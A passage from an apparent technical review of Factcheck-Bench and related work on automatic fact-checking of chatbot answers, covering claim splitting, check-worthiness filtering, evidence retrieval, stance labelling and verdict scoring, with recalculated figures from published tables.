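VeriScore, which extracts only claims it classifies as verifiable, almost never distorts the source but misses nearly half of what it should extract. DnD, which splits sentences and adds context in a single prompt, misses the least but distorts the most. The scoring seems fairly reliable, since the researchers checked whether 80 claims followed from the source and disagreed with GPT-4o on only five. But they also chose the criteria and built the method that does best overall. Claimify discards a whole sentence if it can't resolve an ambiguity in it, so a fact-checker would never see the parts that were clear.

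Some splitting errors have little effect on the result. *VetScore* (2026), a study of long answers to veterinary questions, examined 120 randomly chosen passages and found splitting problems in 11. The splitting slightly changed the meaning of five, did not fully separate the claims in three, left a reference unresolved in two and produced uninformative claims from one. Correcting the 11 by hand and rerunning the checker changed their scores by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 across all 120 passages. This is reassuring for average scores, but a small average change can still include a wrong verdict on an important claim.

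### Deciding what needs checking

Journalists usually consider a claim worth checking if the public would want to know whether it is true. Wang and colleagues assume that someone who asks a chatbot a question cares about every factual claim in the answer. Their annotators labelled each statement as a factual claim, an opinion, not a claim or something else, and judged whether it was worth checking. The second judgement is meant to exclude common knowledge.

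The finished dataset contains no common knowledge of this kind, since all 17 statements that need no check are opinions or non-claims. The benchmark therefore can't test whether a program can identify which facts are safe to leave unchecked.

The annotators also rated how important each claim is to the answer. They put 419 claims in the highest category, 227 in the middle and 32 in the lowest. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that users care about almost the whole answer, but the ratings came from annotators, not users. None of the published scores gives more weight to important claims.

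For its automatic test, Factcheck-Bench asked ChatGPT to classify sentences and claims without examples, and compared its results with those of a program that always outputs "check".

| Task | Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | Always check | 0.891 | 0.445 | 0.500 | 0.471 |
| Sentences | ChatGPT | 0.814 | 0.637 | 0.740 | 0.660 |
| Claims | Always check | 0.975 | 0.325 | 0.333 | 0.329 |
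| Claims | ChatGPT | 0.932 | 0.314 | 0.534 | 0.319 |

"Always check" has the higher accuracy because 277 of the 311 sentences and 661 of the 678 claims in the dataset need checking. The other three columns are averages that count every category equally, regardless of size. On sentences, "always check" has a recall of 1 for those that need checking and 0 for those that don't, so its average recall is 0.5.

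The averages for claims are also misleading because ChatGPT's cover four categories, while those for "always check" cover only three. ChatGPT put seven claims into "other", a category that is empty in the human labels, and this added a score of zero to its averages. Recalculated over the same three categories from the published counts, ChatGPT's recall is 0.71 and its F1 is 0.43, clearly better than "always check". But this result depends on the only claim that the annotators labelled "not a claim", which ChatGPT classified correctly. If ChatGPT had misclassified it, its recall would have been 0.38.

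ChatGPT marked 68 sentences as not worth checking, but 46 of them did need checking. It would also have discarded 33 of the 661 factual claims while correctly skipping five that needed no check. It labelled 12 of the 16 opinions as factual claims.

Discarding a false claim is much worse than letting an opinion through. An opinion that gets through wastes a search and may receive a pointless verdict, but a discarded false claim is never checked, so the error stays in the answer. Wang and colleagues do not report how many of the discarded claims were false. At the dataset's average of 24%, about eight of the 33 claims would be false. If the 46 sentences were of average length, they would contain about 110 claims, 26 of them false. A system that used the sentence filter could then find at most about 83% of the false claims, even with perfect evidence and a perfect verifier. On this dataset,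 checking everything would clearly have been better.

This result is from 2023, and a newer model does better. Metropolitansky and Larson ran Factcheck-GPT's sentence classifier with GPT-4o on the Copilot answers, where people had judged that 63% of the sentences contained a factual claim. The classifier kept 96.1% of those sentences, compared with 83% for ChatGPT on Factcheck-Bench, although the two datasets are too different for an exact comparison. It correctly dropped 56.5% of the sentences without a factual claim. Claimify kept slightly fewer factual sentences (93.9%) but dropped 88.3% of the others, so its accuracy was higher (91.8% against 81.5%). Factcheck-GPT's classifier may still be the better choice if missing a false claim is much worse than running an unnecessary search.

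### Whether splitting improves the verdicts

Wang and colleagues chose to label claims instead of whole sentences partly because of results from FELM, an earlier benchmark, where checkers tended to find more errors after splitting. But Hu, Long and Wang (2024) point out in *Decomposition Dilemmas* that, in the FELM results, splitting into claims made ChatGPT more accurate as a verifier but GPT-4 less accurate.

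Hu and colleagues tested this more systematically. They took texts already labelled as supported or unsupported, split them into claims using different prompts, searched for evidence for each claim, and combined the claim scores into one verdict on the whole text. The table shows some of their results as balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on supported texts and the accuracy on unsupported texts. Guessing would score about 50%.

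| Texts | Verifier | No splitting | VeriScore prompt | FActScore prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims from Wikipedia | AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.9 |
| Claims from Wikipedia | MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 71.1 |
| ChatGPT answers from FELM | MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 56.3 |
| ChatGPT answers from FELM | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 57.9 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting generally helps weak verifiers and hurts strong ones. Simple claims are easier to judge, but each additional claim adds another chance of a bad search or a distorted meaning. The pattern is imperfect, since GPT-4o-mini gained two points with one prompt and lost seven with the other. The amount of splitting also seems to matter, as the FActScore prompt produced almost nine claims per answer on FELM, while the VeriScore prompt produced five.

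They also looked at texts that the verifier judged correctly before splitting but incorrectly afterwards, and found four kinds of error: missing context, vague wording, too many fragments and changed meaning. Rewriting the claims can repair many of these errors. When GPT-4o reviewed the FActScore claims for FELM and the system rewrote them, balanced accuracy rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above the result without splitting.

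Other studies fit this explanation fairly well. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that splitting claims further made almost no difference for GPT-4 at two to four times the cost, and advised against it. That experiment left out the claims from Factcheck-Bench because they were already atomic. For claims about numbers, *QuanTemp* (2024) used relatively small verifiers trained to compare a claim with a text, and reported a 31.6% gain in F1 from splitting. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) used a large language model that reasoned through each numerical claim several times, and splitting claims into sub-questions made its verdicts worse. Some sub-questions were about side issues and misdirected the reasoning, while the repeated attempts already covered a claim's different aspects.

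How a system splits an answer can greatly affect its accuracy. Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, broke claims into fixed slots for who, what, when, where, why and how. In the worst case, this cut a model's accuracy from 88.7% to 61.1%. Having the model check the evidence again against the full claim raised accuracy to 78.7%. Across the ten combinations of model and dataset where splitting had lowered accuracy, this extra check recovered about half of the loss.

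All of these experiments measure the verdict on the original text, so a few wrong verdicts on small claims can make the overall verdict wrong. Factcheck-Bench avoids this problem by scoring each claim separately. Splitting a long answer into claims also shows which part to correct, which a single verdict doesn't do. Accuracy figures for the whole text don't measure this benefit.

Whether splitting helps also depends on the evidence supplied for each claim. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) split 399 complicated claims from Twitter into 1,169 smaller ones, and annotators marked the sentences in news articles that were relevant to each. Splitting clearly improved the verdicts only when the model received the matching sentences with each small claim. When it received the same articles for all of them, splitting did not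 help and often made the verdicts worse. Factcheck-Bench provides separate evidence for every claim, but a program chose the passages.

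## Retrieving evidence for each claim

Factcheck-Bench supplies five passages of evidence with each check-worthy claim. These passages were enough to settle most of the true claims but only about half of the false ones.

### How the program chose five passages

ChatGPT first turns the claim into search queries, an idea Wang and colleagues took from an earlier system called RARR. Google returns web pages for each query. The program uses a sliding window to cut each page into short passages, and a re-ranker scores each passage by the words it shares with the query and how close the two are in meaning. The program then pools the passages from all the queries and keeps the five highest-scoring ones.

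A useful passage can get lost at any of these points. The query may be for the wrong information, Google may not return the right page, the window may separate a sentence from the one that explains it, or the re-ranker may put the passage sixth. The labels cover only the five passages kept, so they can't show where the others were lost. The benchmark also can't directly score a new search method, because that method would return unlabelled passages.

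Annotators searched by hand only when they could not decide from the five passages. Under the guidelines, they should also aim for five passages in a manual search, but one is enough if it settles the claim and comes from a reliable source. They are encouraged to collect more for controversial topics.

### What the annotators found in the passages

Of the 3,305 passages, 2,057 (62%) were unrelated to the fact in the claim, and only 161 (5%) refuted a claim. Even so, because one good passage can be sufficient, the passages were enough for a verdict on 439 claims, but not on the other 222, a third of the total.

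| Stance of the passage | 439 claims with enough evidence | 222 claims without enough evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Supports | 690 | 6 |
| Partially supports | 315 | 76 |
| Refutes | 150 | 11 |
| Irrelevant | 1,040 | 1,017 |
| All passages | 2,195 | 1,110 |

Conflicting evidence was therefore rarely the reason a claim was left undecided. In the group without enough evidence, 92% of the passages were irrelevant and only 17 fully supported or refuted a claim, so at least 205 of the 222 claims had no such passage. For each of these claims, an annotator typically saw five passages, all irrelevant except perhaps one that confirmed a detail.

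Wang and colleagues report that 125 of the 222 claims turned out to be true and 76 false, while 21 stayed undetermined. They do not compare these numbers with the totals for each verdict, but the comparison is easy to make from their counts:

| Final verdict | All claims | Automatic evidence not enough | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 472 | 125 | 26% |
| False | 159 | 76 | 48% |
| Undetermined | 30 | 21 | 70% |

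The search failed almost twice as often for false claims as for true ones. With this many claims, the gap of 21 percentage points has a margin of error of about nine points, or somewhat more because claims from the same answer are related. That is too large a gap to put down to chance. (The last row contains an oddity. Nine of the undetermined claims must be among the 439 for which the annotators said they had enough evidence. Wang and colleagues do not explain how a claim can have enough evidence for a verdict and still not get one.)

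The FActScore filter favoured true claims that this kind of search handles badly. In an ordinary sample of answers, the search would probably fail for fewer than 26% of the true claims, so the actual gap may be larger.

Claims without enough evidence were false more often than the others (38% compared with 19%, leaving out the undetermined claims), but most were true, so a failed search is a poor reason to call a claim false. Even a verifier that read every passage perfectly, but knew nothing else, would fall well short of a perfect score. If it called all the claims without enough evidence false, it would catch every false claim but also reject 125 true ones, for a false-claim F1 of 0.72. If it called them all true, it would miss 76 false claims, for an F1 of 0.69.

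### Why evidence against invented facts is hard to find

Some false claims, such as the claim that Canada is a republic, are easy to refute because they get a well-documented fact wrong. Almost any page about Canada's government describes it as a monarchy. Claims that a language model has made up are much harder to refute. For example, one answer in the prompt for splitting sentences lists the businesswoman Marilyn Carlson Nelson as president of the United States from 2009 to 2013, and nobody has had a reason to write that she was never president.

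Search queries can make this worse by repeating the false premise. A query such as "When was Marilyn Carlson Nelson US president?" would probably return pages about her business career. A list of US presidents would refute the claim, but it does not contain her name, so a re-ranker that scores similarity in wording and meaning is unlikely to rank it highly. A better query, "Who was US president from 2009 to 2013?", leaves out the invented part. Writing it requires reasoning about what would be true if the claim were false.

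Professional fact-checkers have the same difficulty. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) examines how PolitiFact and Snopes refuted 75 misleading claims. The fact-checkers found evidence that directly contradicted the claim in only 20 cases (27%). In 49 cases they instead traced the claim to its origin and showed that the source was unreliable or did not support it. For example, no document stated that COVID-19 vaccines would not kill half a million sharks. The fact-checkers refuted the claim that they would by showing that it rested on a false assumption about squalene, an ingredient that comes from sharks.

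Glockner and colleagues point out that a program can't easily copy this method, because it would need to know where the claim came from, which the claim's text does not include. The problem is arguably worse with a chatbot, since an invented statement may have no source to trace. But the 27% figure does not apply to chatbot answers, because the 75 claims were mostly political rumours and hoaxes, whereas chatbots also make plain mistakes about dates and names, which can be corrected with a reference work. In Factcheck-Bench, the automatically retrieved evidence was enough for 52% of the false claims.

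Searching for a popular falsehood may return more copies of it. *Semi-automated Fact-checking in Portuguese* (2025) lists such copies as one of three typical results of searching for a false claim, along with direct refutations and academic papers that discuss the claim as an example of fake news. A copy matches the claim almost word for word, so a re-ranker based on similarity will rate it highly. But popular falsehoods often have a published fact-check, and *Attacks by Content* (2025) recommends searching databases of these because misleading claims tend to be repeated. This helps with rumours, but not with an error that a chatbot has made only once.

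### Failed searches and facts that nobody has published

Wang and colleagues give two explanations for the 222 unsettled claims: their search method was bad at finding rare knowledge and evidence against false claims, and some facts may not be available in any public text. The first is better supported, because annotators who searched online by hand reached a verdict on 201 of the 222 claims, or 91%. The 125 true claims among them mostly concerned specialist subjects or facts little known outside a particular country, company or region.

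Annotators may have judged some of the 76 false claims false only because they found nothing to support them. In the example about the king of Canada, the Walk of Fame claim is marked as a hallucination to delete, but no evidence against it is shown. Wang and colleagues do not report how many claims were judged false because a source contradicted them and how many because a search found no support.

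The remaining 21 claims may not all be unpublished facts either, since a specialist might be able to settle the ones that require expert knowledge. The right output for an unpublished fact is "not enough evidence", no matter how good the search engine is.

A fact can also be public without appearing in any single passage. Wang and colleagues give the example of whether Aristotle used a laptop. No source discusses this, but the answer follows from when Aristotle lived and when laptops were invented. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) found similar problems in several other benchmarks. Failures on climate claims were concentrated in cases where no single Wikipedia passage was sufficient and the system did not find all the passages needed. On scientific claims, retrieval mostly failed when the claim used different terms from the research abstract. A better re-ranker might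 solve the problem of terms, but a system that scores passages one at a time cannot detect that two of them are useful only together.

### Wikipedia or the whole web

Wikipedia is a convenient source because it is edited, fairly consistent and available as a fixed copy, so researchers can repeat an experiment years later with the same text. It also suits biographies of famous people, the subject of the original FActScore experiments. But it leaves out much of what people ask chatbots about, and Wang and colleagues attribute their lower verdict scores with Wikipedia to this limited coverage.

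The web covers far more, including a lot that is wrong. A checker that uses it has to assess how reliable each source is, which the re-ranker in Factcheck-Bench does not do. Search results also change over time, and Wang and colleagues worry that they could come to include text written by language models. The checker might then treat one model's error as evidence for another's.

### Searching for the opposite of the claim

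Most search tools look for texts similar to the query, and a text that contradicts a claim can be just as similar to it as one that agrees. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with about 63,000 pairs of documents. Each pair had an original and a copy in which a language model had rewritten one passage to support the opposite statement. In one original, a child's white blood cell count returns to normal after an infection, while in the edited copy it often stays high.

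Two embedding models, which compare texts by turning them into lists of numbers, scored the original higher in 56% and 52% of the pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance. BM25, an older method based on shared words, scored the original higher in 69% of pairs, and in 84% of those with the smallest edits. The pairs are imperfect, since one of the two human reviewers thought that only 58% of the edited documents in a sample had stopped supporting the original statement. BM25's result is also not clearly an advantage for fact-checking, because consistently favoring the original pushes the contradicting version down the list. The embedding models give a contradicting text a nearly even chance of ranking above a supporting one, but that helps little when supporting texts far outnumber contradicting ones.

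An obvious remedy is to search for contradictions separately. *Negation is Not Semantic* (Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues, 2026) did this for a medical evaluation in which systems had to find research articles for and against a given sentence. The team's more elaborate designs based on embeddings had almost completely failed to find contradictions, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.023. (This measure is 1 if the first result is always correct and 0.5 if the first correct result is always in second place.) Their final design uses BM25 for both searches. For supporting evidence, it re-ranks the best 100 articles. For contradictions, it goes through 1,000 articles, keeps only sentences with a negation such as "no evidence of", and has a small language model pick out those that contradict the claim.

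This design scored 0.750 on contradictions in SciFact and came second among all teams in the official contradiction test. The negation filter suits medical papers, which often report that a treatment had no effect, but web pages usually refute a chatbot's claim by giving the correct name or date, without negation. For example, the filter would discard "Canada is a constitutional monarchy", even though it refutes "Canada is a republic".

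*SparseCL* (2024) avoids fixed patterns by training embeddings to preserve the small differences that make two sentences contradict each other. It improved accuracy by more than 30% on two collections, but GPT-4 wrote the contradictions in both, and these may be easier to recognise than contradictions on real web pages.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ToE*, built a checker that can choose to search for counter-evidence. Without this option, its accuracy on false claims fell from 75% to 50%, while accuracy on true claims fell only from 92% to 83%. This is what one would expect if false claims need their own kind of search. But the percentages fit a hand-collected set of 30 claims, 12 of them false, so the drop from 75% to 50% would be only three claims. Removing the search of academic papers raised accuracy on false claims to 83%, which shows how much these figures can move for no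 good reason.

### Learning how to search

The program behind Factcheck-Bench searches only once, whatever it finds. Newer systems, such as Xie and colleagues' FIRE, use the results to decide whether to search again, and some learn from practice how to make that decision.

In *OpenFC*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, to choose between searching, opening a page and giving a verdict. They first trained it to imitate 4,361 successful investigations that a stronger model had supervised. They then used reinforcement learning on harder claims, with rewards for correct verdicts and smaller rewards for avoiding unnecessary searches. Its average accuracy on six benchmarks was 70.4%, compared with 50.6% for the same model with the same tools but without this training.

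More searching explains at most part of the trained model's advantage over the untrained one, which made only about two tool calls per claim. After the imitation stage, the model made 9.9 calls and reached 57.7%. Reinforcement learning then added almost 13 points while the number of calls fell to 9.1. On one benchmark, the share of exactly repeated searches and page visits fell from 8.3% to 0.2%, so the model also searched less wastefully.

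Training raised accuracy by an average of about 25 points on the three benchmarks that supplied training claims, but by only about 14 on the other three. Some of the gain may come from better judging rather than better searching, because the model learned both at the same time and the scores measure only the final label.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Verdict to Process*, come closer to separating the two. Their system, ProFact, writes questions about a claim, searches a fixed collection of web documents for the answers and then gives a verdict. Training rewards it for questions and answers that resemble those of human fact-checkers, as well as for correct verdicts. They tested it on AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims. The main AVeriTeC score counts a verdict as correct only if the evidence is also good enough. ProFact scored between 46.2 and 48.0, depending on the underlying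 model, while HerO, a strong earlier system, scored between 42.8 and 44.4.

When Yang and colleagues rewarded only the final verdict, the AVeriTeC score fell to between 31.0 and 39.0, while plain accuracy fell much less, by four to seven points. The models trained this way still got most verdicts right, but more often without adequate evidence. Labels for the earlier steps are apparently a better signal than a correct verdict for teaching a model to search. The comparison somewhat overstates ProFact's advantage, because its training rewards similarity to the human questions and answers, and the evidence part of the AVeriTeC score depends on a similar match.

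## Judging whether a piece of evidence supports or refutes a claim

A fact-checker has to decide how each of a claim's five passages relates to it. In the 2023 tests, models did worst at recognising passages that refute a claim, which a checker most needs in order to catch errors. When ChatGPT labelled a passage as refuting a claim, it was wrong nine times out of ten.

### The four labels

Wang and colleagues define four stances. A passage supports a claim if the claim follows from it, and partially supports it if it contains only some of the claim's information. It refutes the claim if it is about the same event and states the clear opposite of all or part of the claim. It is irrelevant if it contains nothing about the fact in the claim.

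The passage in the earlier SpaceX example confirms that Elon Musk is the CEO but does not establish whether he is also the founder and chief engineer, so it partially supports the claim. A passage confirming that he holds all three titles would support the claim, one that named somebody else as chief engineer would refute it, and one about the price of a rocket launch would be irrelevant.

Earlier methods had no good label for the Musk passage. RARR, as Wang and colleagues describe it, answers the same question once from the claim and once from the passage. If the answers match, it labels the passage as supporting the claim, and otherwise as refuting it. Other systems use natural language inference, which decides whether one text follows from another and labels the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Labeling the passage "supports" would accept two titles that it doesn't confirm.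 "Refutes" is wrong because nothing in the passage contradicts the claim, and "irrelevant" would discard good evidence that he is the CEO.

Such cases are common. The annotators used "partially supports" for 391 of the 3,305 passages, more than twice as often as "refutes".

### Where the labels blur

The new label, "partially supports", overlaps with "refutes". Wang and colleagues suggest it for a passage that mentions eggs and honey when the claim is that the cook in a recipe heats eggs and sugar. But if the passage is about the same recipe, honey in place of sugar arguably meets their definition of "refutes", which is a clear opposite to part of the claim. The guidelines say to correct the refuted part when one passage supports part of a claim and another refutes a different part, but they don't say how to label a single passage that does both.

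"Refutes" and "irrelevant" are also hard to separate, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They require a refuting passage to contain a clear opposite fact, but this rule is difficult to apply when the reader has to infer the contradiction. A strict annotator might call a list of US presidents irrelevant to the claim that Marilyn Carlson Nelson was president, even though the list proves the claim false. Conversely, an annotator who knows the claim is false may be tempted to label an article about her business career "refutes".

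The stance labels have no published agreement figure, and some of the mistakes counted against the models below may be mistakes in the labels.

### How the models scored

Wang and colleagues tested ChatGPT and the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA2, an open model from Meta, on pairs of a claim and a passage. The prompts contained no worked examples. With four labels, ChatGPT had an accuracy of 0.365 and a macro-F1 (the unweighted average of each label's F1 score) of 0.332. Random guessing scored 0.255 and 0.215. LLaMA2 did worse than guessing, at 0.202 and 0.155, and almost never chose "partially supports".

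Wang and colleagues then merged the two kinds of support into one label. They also added RoBERTa-large-mnli, a much smaller model trained for natural language inference, and treated its "neutral" label as "irrelevant".

| Method, three labels | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | F1 on "supports" | F1 on "refutes" | F1 on "irrelevant" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 | 0.401 | 0.299 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.61 |
| ChatGPT | 0.567 | 0.483 | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
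| RoBERTa-large-mnli | 0.607 | 0.512 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.60 |

LLaMA2 and ChatGPT both have very low F1 scores on "refutes". The main text of the paper gives about 0.1 for both models, but the appendix gives 0.22 for ChatGPT. The appendix is more likely to be right, because its three F1 scores for ChatGPT average to the published macro-F1.

The accuracy column is not much use here. A program that labelled every passage "irrelevant" would have an accuracy of 0.62, higher than any of the three models, and would never find any evidence for or against anything. (Its macro-F1 would be 0.26.)

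Merging two labels makes the task easier, but this accounts for only about half of ChatGPT's improvement in accuracy from 0.365 to 0.567. Merging the labels in its four-label results raises accuracy only to 0.463. ChatGPT must therefore have labelled the passages again with three choices. Judging by the published precision and recall, it used "refutes" roughly 600 times this time, instead of 1,002.

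RoBERTa's small lead is a little surprising for a model of its size, and the scoring may understate its ability. In natural language inference, the Musk passage is neutral because the claim might be true but does not follow from the passage. The three-label test counts the passage as support, so RoBERTa is marked wrong for giving the answer it was trained to give. But this mismatch does not explain its poor result on "refutes".

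### A thousand refutations, a hundred of them right

The paper's appendix compares ChatGPT's four labels with the human ones. The rows are the human labels and the columns are ChatGPT's.

| Human label | Supports | Partially supports | Refutes | Irrelevant | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports | 337 | 222 | 102 | 35 | 696 |
| Partially supports | 102 | 133 | 101 | 55 | 391 |
| Refutes | 9 | 33 | 100 | 19 | 161 |
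| Irrelevant | 218 | 503 | 699 | 637 | 2,057 |
| All | 666 | 891 | 1,002 | 746 | 3,305 |

ChatGPT chose "refutes" more often than any other label, but was right in only 100 of 1,002 cases. Of the other 902 passages, 699 were irrelevant and 203 supported the claim at least in part. These false alarms made up nearly all of its errors with this label. It found 100 of the 161 passages that refute a claim, a recall of 0.62, and mistook only nine of the rest for full support.

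ChatGPT's precision and F1 for "refutes" are low partly because only 5% of the passages refute a claim. It wrongly chose "refutes" for 29% of the passages that do not refute their claim. With the actual mix of passages, its precision is 0.10 and its F1 is 0.17. If half of the passages refuted their claim, the same error rates would give a precision of 0.68 and an F1 of 0.65. For half of ChatGPT's "refutes" labels to be correct at the same recall, the 29% would have to fall to about 3%.

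But rarity is only part of the explanation, because a 29% error rate is high for any mix of passages. ChatGPT even labelled more of the irrelevant passages "refutes" than "irrelevant", probably because it mistook a lack of support for contradiction. The retrieval program picked these passages because they resembled the claim, so many of them probably deal with the right subject without mentioning the fact in question. Faulty human labels can't account for much of the error. Even if a tenth of the 699 passages did refute their claims, ChatGPT's precision would be only 0.17.

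### What this does to a true claim

Errors on single passages add up quickly when each claim has five. Consider a true claim with two supporting passages and three irrelevant ones. According to the table, ChatGPT labels an irrelevant passage "refutes" in 699 of 2,057 cases (34%) and a supporting one in 102 of 696 (15%). If its errors on the five passages are independent, then

chance of no false "refutes" = (1 − 0.34)³ × (1 − 0.15)² ≈ 0.21

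The claim therefore has about a 79% chance of at least one false refutation and about a 39% chance of two or more. For a true claim whose five passages are all irrelevant, the chance of at least one false refutation rises to 87%.

These figures are calculated from the published counts, and the errors are probably not independent. An oddly worded claim could cause ChatGPT to misjudge several of its passages. The errors would then fall on fewer claims, and the real share of true claims affected would be below 79%. Still, a checker that rejected a claim because of one refuting passage would reject a large share of true claims. Even a much better model, with a false alarm rate of 5% per passage, would produce at least one false refutation for 23% of true claims with five passages.

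### The same passages in LLM-AggreFact

Most of these claim-passage pairs are now part of LLM-AggreFact, a larger test set released in 2024 with the MiniCheck models. *MiniCheck* lists the decontextualized claims from Factcheck-Bench and their passages as one of the test set's ten datasets. The LLM-AggreFact leaderboard, *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, now includes an eleventh dataset and ranks models on all eleven. The Factcheck-Bench part has 1,537 pairs for development and 1,566 for testing, in total about 200 fewer than the original. Claims from the same answer are always in the same half.

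LLM-AggreFact has only two labels, though, for whether the passage supports the claim. Full support became "supported", and the other three stances became "unsupported". In the original data, that second group is 79% irrelevant passages, 15% partial support and only 6% refutations. According to *MiniCheck*, contradictions were dropped as a separate class because they are rare.

This also changed how partial support is counted. The three-label test of Wang and colleagues counted it as support, but LLM-AggreFact counts it as no support, so the same answer about the Musk passage can be right in one test and wrong in the other.

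ChatGPT does much better on the two-label question. LLM-AggreFact uses balanced accuracy, and ChatGPT's four-label answers from 2023 would score about 68% on this measure, because all 699 irrelevant passages that it labelled "refutes" would count as correctly rejected. *MiniCheck* reports a similar 70.8% for a later version of GPT-3.5 on the test half. A good score on LLM-AggreFact is therefore no evidence that a model can tell a refutation from an irrelevant passage.

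The MiniCheck models never learn to distinguish refuted claims from unsupported ones. Their training data include documents that GPT-4 wrote so that each fact in a claim follows only from two sentences taken together. Removing either sentence creates a document that no longer supports the claim. Other examples come from real news articles with one sentence cut out. Both kinds of example train the model to detect missing support. The best version was also trained on older natural language inference pairs, with "contradiction" and "neutral" merged into "unsupported". The output of such a model can show that it found no support for a claim, but not whether the claim has been disproved. This matters a good deal for Factcheck-Bench, because the search found too little evidence for a quarter of the true claims.

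MiniCheck's main advantage is its price. Running the best version on the original test set of 13,000 pairs cost 24 cents, compared with $107 for GPT-4, and the two had nearly the same average score. On the pairs from Factcheck-Bench, however, MiniCheck scored five points lower than GPT-4.

### Scores up to November 2026

The newest scores come from *GauntletScore* (2026), in which Hobbs and Hinson compared their own system with the leaderboard. Several of the current leaders are "decision models", which answer closed questions with a probability instead of writing text. GauntletScore combines two of these with a general-purpose model. The scores for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are leaderboard results that *HalluGuard* (2025) reproduced.

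| Model or system | Year | Balanced accuracy on the Factcheck-Bench pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2024 | 70.8% |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 2024 | 74.7% |
| GPT-4 | 2024 | 79.9% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 77.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 77.8% |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 2026 | 77.0% |
| Decider v1.2 | 2026 | 78.7% |
| nimble-v4-max | 2026 | 80.2% |
| Clef | 2026 | 80.8% |
| GauntletScore | 2026 | 80.9% |

The best score has risen by one point in more than two years. This rise may be due to chance, because the test half has only 376 supported pairs, which gives each score a margin of error of about ±2.4 points. The ranking of the 2026 systems is unreliable for the same reason.

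Hobbs and Hinson own the company that sells GauntletScore, so their comparison needs some care, but their results on these pairs are not very favorable to it. One of the decision models inside their system scored 81.3% by itself, slightly more than the whole system. The general-purpose model, which they describe only as a frontier model, scored 78.3% on a sample of 272 pairs.

Models have probably made some progress at reading a 100-word passage since early 2024, so the labels may be keeping the scores low. GauntletScore correctly rejected 89% of the unsupported pairs but accepted only 73% of the supported ones, compared with an average of 82% across all eleven datasets. Perhaps the annotators, who could see the whole answer, accepted passages that leave part of a claim unstated, while the models are stricter. Ambiguous items would also limit any model's score, and Seo and colleagues found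 eight in a sample of 100.

The cutoff between "yes" and "no" also affects scores, at least for small models. SummaC-CV, an older checker, scored 53.4% with the standard cutoff, hardly better than guessing, but 74.3% with a cutoff chosen on the development half. The leaderboard tests every model without such tuning, and LLM-AggreFact notes that the largest models gain little from it.

Some more direct recent evidence on irrelevant passages comes from a different dataset, AVeriTeC. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave open models 300 claims from it, with only passages written for other claims. The models should have declined to decide, and they reached a decision on just 7% to 14% of the claims. The researchers do not count all of these decisions as errors, because a model may know the answer from its training. The result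 looks far better than ChatGPT's in 2023, but the task was easier. Passages written for another claim are usually about another subject, whereas the irrelevant passages in Factcheck-Bench had ranked among the five best matches in a web search.

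## Deciding whether a claim is true or false

A fact-checker has to reach one verdict from several pieces of evidence that may conflict. Factcheck-Bench's annotators followed a written rule for this, while most automatic checkers have a language model read all the evidence at once. In the tests published with the benchmark, the best checker had an F1 of 0.63 on false claims. Wang and colleagues concluded that false claims are harder to recognise than true ones, which is right for the weakest model they tested. But the two strongest systems caught most of the false claims, and their main fault was rejecting more than a quarter of the true ones.

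### The annotators' rule

The guidelines ask for two judgements on each passage, its stance and whether its source is reliable. The annotator sets aside the irrelevant passages and looks at what is left:

- If the passages only support the claim, it stays as it is.
- If they only refute it, the annotator corrects it.
- If some support it and others refute it, the annotator compares the two sides by the number of passages and the reliability of their sources, and corrects the claim only if the refuting side is stronger.
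- If some refute it and others partially support it, the annotator checks whether they concern the same part of the claim. If they do, the annotator weighs them against each other as in any other conflict. If they don't, only the refuted part needs correcting.

One passage partially supported the claim that Elizabeth II has been head of state of Canada for 20 years, and two refuted it. If the first confirms that she was head of state and the others give a different number of years, the passages don't conflict, and the annotator only has to change the number.

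The guidelines do not explain how to trade the number of passages against their reliability. The simplest formula that fits them gives each passage a weight r, which is 1 for a reliable source and 0 for an unreliable one:

correct the claim if (sum of r over refuting passages) > (sum of r over supporting passages)

Under this rule, three anonymous blog posts would have no effect on the verdict if one encyclopedia article contradicted them. An annotator could reasonably give the posts some weight, though, and Wang and colleagues say that how to combine conflicting stances is an open question. The rule also doesn't cover claims whose only evidence is partial support.

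Even so, comparing the two sides is much safer than rejecting a claim at the first refutation. In the earlier example of a true claim with two supporting passages and three irrelevant ones, the chance of at least one false refutation was about 79% at ChatGPT's 2023 error rates. The chance that refutations would outnumber supporting labels was only about 15%, counting full and partial support alike, treating all sources as equally reliable and assuming independent errors. Comparing the two sides helps less when the search has failed. If all five passages are irrelevant, the chance of wrongly rejecting the true claim is still about 39%.

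### Reading all the evidence at once

In the FActScore and FacTool methods, which Wang and colleagues tested, the verifier receives the claim and the retrieved text in one prompt and returns "true" or "false", without giving a separate stance for each passage.

A model that sees all the passages together can combine a date from one with a name from another, which a stance label for a single passage can't express. It can also draw on what it learned in training if the search finds nothing useful. But this method leaves no record of which passage decided the verdict, and any weighing of sources happens inside the model.

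In the benchmark's verdict test, each checker starts from the annotators' claims but has to find its own evidence, so the scores measure searching and judging together.

### The published scores

Wang and colleagues tested two language models as verifiers, each with Wikipedia and with web pages from Google as the source. They also tested Perplexity.ai, a commercial service that answers questions from its own web search, and their own Factcheck-GPT, which combines Google search with GPT-4.

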